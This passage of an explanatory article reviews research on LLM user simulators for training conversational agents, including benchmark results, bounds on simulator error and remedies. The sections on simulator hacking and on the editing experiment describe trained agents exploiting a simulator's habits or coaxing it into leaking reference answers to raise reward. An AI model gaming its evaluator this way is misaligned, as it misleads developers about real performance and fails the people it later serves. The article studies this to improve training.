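A real customer might open with "Hi, I need help with a return" and wait, while a simulated one often gives a full name, email address and order number in the first message. When something goes wrong, people complain, but simulators tend to politely suggest another approach. Zhou and colleagues detected these behaviours by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate, but some gaps between real and simulated users are too large to be explained by matching errors.

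An index from 0 to 100 combined six measures of similarity to people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

Describing real behaviour in the prompt didn't work well as a remedy in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings and ran it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people.

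Most general-purpose models made the agent's work easier than people did. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour made it harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' failure to follow complicated task instructions. A simulator could therefore produce the right overall success rate by being too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others.

### A simulator that breaks its own rules

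A simulator can also fail by ignoring its instructions. Jain and Sandhu tested seven models as simulated customers on 375 tasks. On the airline tasks, the success rate of their GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 64% to 92%, depending only on which model played the customer.

The agent's success rate reflects only some of the simulator's faults. When the simulated customer abandoned or changed its goal, the success rate fell by about 52 percentage points on average. Early disclosure was more common (480 cases against 134) but changed the rate by only about 4 points. On telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated customer, although Sonnet followed all of its instructions in only 47% of those conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%.

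Simulated users also make mistakes other than talking too soon. In one successful telecom conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

Jain and Sandhu did not train any policies, so they can't say how much damage such users do. They also measured only how well the simulated users obeyed the benchmark's instructions, and a simulator could follow every instruction and still behave nothing like a real customer.

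The simulators that followed instructions more reliably were not always the most expensive. Gemma-31B, an open model, followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, at about 1.75 cents per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 86.4%, at about three times the cost. For a training run with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, the simulated customer would cost about $1,100 with Gemma and $3,600 with Gemini.

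### Simulator hacking

A policy that practises long enough with one simulated user can learn to exploit that user's habits. For example, it might find a phrasing that makes the simulator give extra hints. Researchers call this simulator hacking. The success test may be sound, but the policy passes it in a way that works only with that simulator.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, produced this effect by making the simulated customer more predictable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on customer-service tasks, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and compared two settings of its temperature. Temperature controls how much a language model varies its choice of words. If p_i is the model's original probability for word i, temperature T changes it to

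$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible next words. At a temperature of 1, it samples them in those proportions. At 0.1, it samples the most likely word 99.4% of the time, so the simulated customer says nearly the same thing whenever the situation recurs.

The agent with the predictable, low-temperature customer learned faster and earned more reward in training. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench. With DeepSeek-V3.2 still playing the customer, the low-temperature agent kept its high scores. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at a temperature of 1 stayed stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

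A developer looking only at the training reward would have chosen the worse agent, and a test with the same simulator would have confirmed the choice. Schatzmann and colleagues had described this mistake two decades earlier.

Raising the temperature is a limited remedy because it varies the customer's wording, but the same model still plays every customer, with the same tendency to cooperate. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding different models, personas and interruptions. Their experiment measured only whether the agent's skill transferred to another language model, not to people.

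### How wrong can simulated practice be?

Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the difference between a policy's results with a simulator and with real users. It has the same form as their limit on the effect of a change in policy. Here δ_i measures how far the simulator's replies at turn i differ from a real user's, on the same scale from 0 to 2 and averaged over the situations that the policy reaches with real users:

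$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

As before, H is the number of turns and R_max is the largest absolute reward possible for one turn. If the simulator moves 10% of the probability from one reply to another at each of ten turns, every δ_i is 0.2 and the limit is 11 times R_max. This is a weak guarantee, because the returns of two ten-turn dialogues can differ by at most 20 times R_max. If only the last turn earns a reward, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.2 × 10 × R_max, or 2 times R_max. This is the full difference between the worst and best possible rewards, so the limit provides no guarantee.

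Current simulators are probably further off than that. In any turn where a simulator would be polite 49% of the time and people 15%, δ_i is at least 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. But politeness may not affect the booking, and this limit, like the earlier one, describes only the worst case.

It also applies to only one fixed policy. Training changes the policy, steering it towards conversations in which the simulator's responses lead to better results than a person's would. A simulator that seemed accurate with the original policy may therefore be much less accurate in the conversations the trained policy produces.

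### Static, interactive and calibrated training

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on maths tutoring and document editing. They trained a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, in three ways. Static training used recorded conversation histories. Interactive training used live practice with Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to play the user. Calibrated training used the same simulator after it had been trained further on example conversations. The editing score is BLEU, measured against a reference document, and ± is the standard deviation over three runs.

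| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing score | Length in editing (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 |
| Static | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 |
| Interactive | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 |
| Calibrated | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 |

In maths, both kinds of live practice beat training on recorded histories. In editing, the model did worse after practice with the prompted simulator than it did before any training, and it produced much longer output. The editing result contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interactive training consistently beats static training.

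They blame uncalibrated simulators that accept bad work or give away the answer. Acceptance alone can't have raised the editing reward, since a program computed it from the final document. Leaked answers are a more plausible cause. The simulated user could see the reference document, so the policy could have gained reward by getting the user to reveal the text, which would fail with a more careful user.

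The calibrated simulator fixed the editing problem, but it learned from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, rather than from people. Wang and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour, yet Qwen3-235B played the user in all the examples, which were 1,860 maths and 16,028 editing conversations. It also supplied the histories for static training, played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. The calibrated simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, so the experiment shows mainly that a policy does better when its practice partner resembles its test partner, and doesn't establish whether Qwen3-235B resembles people.

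Two of the smaller differences could also be due to chance. The calibrated simulator leads the prompted one by 2.2 points in maths, which is less than the standard deviation of the prompted runs, and it leads static training by 0.8 points in editing.

### Simulators that learn from people's messages

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the choice of simulator matters to people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same learning method and judges, changing only the simulated user. All four simulators used Qwen2.5-14B. Three were prompted to role-play a user, and the fourth was trained to write the human side of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT.

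They then ran three kinds of test. WildBench contains 1,024 real conversations, and judges check the assistant's next reply against a list of requirements. In the other automatic tests, each assistant talked to simulators it may not have trained with, and judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the human-trained simulator |
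|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Trained on human messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the basic role-player as the user, all four trained assistants look equally good. The human-trained simulator separates them by almost ten points, in the same order as WildBench. The assistant trained with that simulator also does best with every role-player, including those not used in its training.

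Finally, 283 people used two assistants side by side on writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9), so its 20-point improvement in simulation produced no detectable benefit for people. The assistant trained with the human-based simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player.

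A larger role-player didn't help much. Replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-32B raised the share of WildBench requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, which is within the margin of error. With simulators trained on human messages, the share rose from 60.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 64.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player is more fluent but no more typical of real users, while a larger model trained on real messages imitates those users better.

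These results may not extend to booking systems. On WildBench, the advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. The human study covered only writing and required no database lookups.

The human-trained simulator also inherits the limits of its corpus. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people may treat newer assistants differently. Suh and colleagues partly checked this with a simulator trained on chats from a different period with different assistants. The assistant trained on human messages still scored highest, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the next best.

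### Teaching a simulator to be difficult

Imitating users' messages may not teach a simulator why people write them. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator in several stages to address this. The simulator first learned to predict users' messages in human conversations, then learned from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which people reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for realistic behaviour, including 13 habits found in ThoughtTrace, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the request or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

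Phan and colleagues used the finished simulator, MIMESIS, to train agents on tasks like those in UserRL, and trained others in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both groups in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither group had encountered. The average score was 29.54 after training with MIMESIS and 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS agents scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

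In a further version, a coaching model read the simulator's private thoughts after each conversation and wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the agent's reply that it would have been more likely to write if it had seen the note. This raised the average to 31.09. The agent doesn't see any notes once it is in use, so it has to anticipate what users leave unsaid.

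All nine test users were language models, so the results show that the agents' skill carried over to unfamiliar simulators, but not that people would prefer those agents. The two training users also differed in too many ways to tell whether the human conversations, the reported thoughts or the difficult habits explain the agents' results.

One argument for MIMESIS needs checking. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, and in 82.4 to 84.4% when three leading language models played the customer. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people using an older agent, GPT-5.2. If both papers report the same measurement, part of the gap comes from the newer agent rather than from easier customers.

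### What is worth paying for?

Making the simulated users more varied is the easiest remedy. Raising the temperature takes no extra work, and in experiments by Suh and colleagues, personas and real opening messages were each associated with better assistants. But users simulated by one model still vary around how that model typically portrays a user, and the trial with GPT-5 mini shows that a new persona can make the simulator less realistic overall.

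Training on human messages has better support, because it is the only remedy here whose effect people confirmed in a controlled comparison of simulators built on current language models. But it requires a suitable corpus. Millions of people chat with general assistants, but far fewer recordings exist of customers trying to change a flight with an AI agent, and a company's recordings of old calls with human staff may not show how customers treat a machine.

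Testing a policy with a simulator it wasn't trained on can reveal overtraining but doesn't fix it. Such tests exposed the overtrained policies of both Schatzmann and Zeng with little effort, but they can't expose a fault that the simulators share. If every available language model gives its order number too early when playing the user, an agent that never learned to ask for it will pass with all of them. The test simulator also has to stay out of development, because keeping whichever version scores best with it optimises the agent for that simulator too.

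Only trials with people can catch shared faults, and the number of conversations they require depends on the size of the difference being measured. A team needs about 90 conversations with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success from 50% to 70% at the usual 0.05 threshold, and about 1,400 with each to detect one from 65% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it. A small trial of this kind can confirm a large gain or show that it isn't real, but it can't settle a difference of two or three points. Simulated users can supply the thousands of conversations needed for that, but the error they introduce may be larger than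 the difference itself.
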